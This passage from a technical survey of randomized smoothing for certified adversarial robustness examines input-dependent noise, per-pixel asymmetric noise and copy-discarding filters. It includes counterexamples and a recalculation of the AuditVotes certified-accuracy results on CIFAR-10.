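This avoids the error in the one-dimensional example because the method never bases a decision on the exact input. An attack can influence the decision only by shifting the first noisy copy, and the certificate already allows for that. Privacy theory calls the combined accounting composition. If the two steps add Gaussian noise with scales σ₁ and σ₂ to the full input, a shift δ is as detectable from both results together as it would be from a single copy with noise scale σ, where

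1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂².

The certified radius is then σΦ⁻¹(p_A), where σ is the combined noise scale. If a combined σ of 0.5 is split equally between two steps, each step needs a noise scale of 0.71. In principle the split loses no information, because averaging the two noisy copies gives a single copy with σ = 0.5.

This approach adapts the processing but keeps the noise budget the same for every input, so it can't give a distant input like 5 a larger total σ than a nearby one like 0. Sun and colleagues make this criticism and add that the two-step method is designed for ℓ∞ attacks and does not carry over to ℓ2.

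### Different noise for different pixels

Noise can also vary across the pixels of one image. Hong, Kundu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*, give every coordinate i its own noise scale σᵢ. Dividing each coordinate by its σᵢ turns this into ordinary smoothing with a noise scale of 1, so g's answer is safe against every perturbation with

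√(Σ(δᵢ/σᵢ)²) < Φ⁻¹(p_A).

The certified region is an ellipsoid. It extends furthest along the coordinates with the most noise, but the largest ℓ2 ball that fits inside it has radius min(σᵢ)Φ⁻¹(p_A). Hong and colleagues therefore also report a measure based on volume, which replaces the smallest σᵢ with the geometric mean of all the σᵢ. If half of the colour values have a noise scale of 0.25 and the other half have 1, the region has the same volume as a ball certified with σ = 0.5 everywhere, but its certified ℓ2 radius is half as large. An attacker who can choose which pixels to change will choose those with little noise, so the volume does not measure protection against the worst attack of a given length.

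They propose three ways to choose the noise scales. The first is a fixed pattern with less noise at the centre of the image, where the object usually is. The second learns one pattern for a whole dataset. Both are sound because every input gets the same noise scales. The third uses a network to generate a new pattern for each image, so it is open to the same objection as any other σ(x).

Hong and colleagues agree that this objection applies to earlier methods, including the one that needed a memory. They say their method avoids it because the noise depends only on the clean image x and stays the same for every perturbed version of x. Under that definition, their theorem follows directly from the ordinary one.

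The definition does not match how anyone would use the classifier, because a system that receives an attacked image doesn't have the clean one and so cannot generate the clean image's noise pattern. The prediction procedure in the same paper generates the noise from whatever image it receives. An attacked image can therefore get a different pattern, and the theorem does not cover its vote. The same definition would make the false certificate in the one-dimensional example valid, since the answer at 0 would be A if the system kept using σ = 5 there.

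The paper reports improvements of up to 182.6% in certified accuracy at large radii. Any gains from the two fixed patterns hold for a deployed classifier if they are measured by ℓ2 radius. Gains from the third method would need a proof that the pattern stays constant near x. Sun and colleagues' approach could provide that proof if the network chose from a short list of patterns, but not if it can produce a slightly different pattern for every input.

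### Discarding some of the noisy copies

Even with a fixed σ, the noise can depend on the input if the system throws away some of the noisy copies, for example by counting only those on which the network is confident. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) shows that the ordinary formula can fail in this case.

Suppose a system discards nine copies out of ten and labels 90% of the rest A. A's share of the counted votes is 0.9, but the probability that a copy is both kept and labelled A is 0.09. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues limits how much this probability can change when the input moves, but it does not limit the change in A's share, because the proportion of copies kept can also change.

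In their one-dimensional counterexample, σ is 1 and the system keeps only the copies below −1, which f labels A, and those above 1, which f labels B. At the input −0.1, A gets 57.6% of the counted votes, so the formula gives a radius of 0.19, but g's answer changes at 0, only 0.1 away.

The error grows as the discarded gap widens. If the system keeps only copies below −3 or above 3, A gets 90% of the counted votes for an input at −0.33. The formula then gives a radius of 1.28, almost four times the true distance to the boundary. Khilji and colleagues prove that for any share of the counted votes between one half and 1, a wide enough gap puts the boundary arbitrarily close to the input. So without some knowledge of which copies the system discards, the renormalised vote cannot certify any positive radius.

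The repair is simple. Let s_A be the probability that a noisy copy is both kept and labelled A, and s_B the same for the runner-up. Discarding copies doesn't change which class has the most votes, so g is safe within

(σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(s_A) − Φ⁻¹(s_B)).

This needs no extra runs of the network, since the procedure only has to count the discarded copies in the total when it calculates the probabilities. In the example with the wider gap, it gives a radius of 0.33, which is exactly the distance to the boundary.

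The mistake has affected a published system, AuditVotes (2026), which discards copies on which the network's highest class probability is 0.9 or less, then puts each class's share of the remaining votes into the ordinary formula. Khilji and colleagues recalculated the AuditVotes results at radius 0.5 with σ = 0.25. CIFAR-10.1 is a newer test set collected to resemble CIFAR-10.

| Calculation | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 |
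|---|---|---|
| Renormalised vote (unsound) | 60.1% | 44.1% |
| Corrected certificate | 32.0% | 17.5% |
| No copies discarded | 39.2% | 24.0% |

With a valid certificate, the filter lowers certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 7 percentage points, although it had seemed to raise it by 21. Khilji and colleagues also looked for actual failures among 128 images that they had selected before running the network. For 12 of them, they confirmed that the answer changed inside the claimed radius, at 86% to 99% of that radius.

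Some filters preserve a useful guarantee. If the set of kept copies is convex, the ordinary formula remains valid for the renormalised vote. For other sets, it is enough to prove that the kept noise spreads no more than the original Gaussian in any direction, but the certificate then has to use the weaker Rényi argument of Li, Wang and colleagues. Khilji and colleagues built a filter with this property and tested it on 2,000 images. At radius 0.5, it certified 381 images, compared with none for the corrected certificate above and 529 for ordinary smoothing, which discards nothing.
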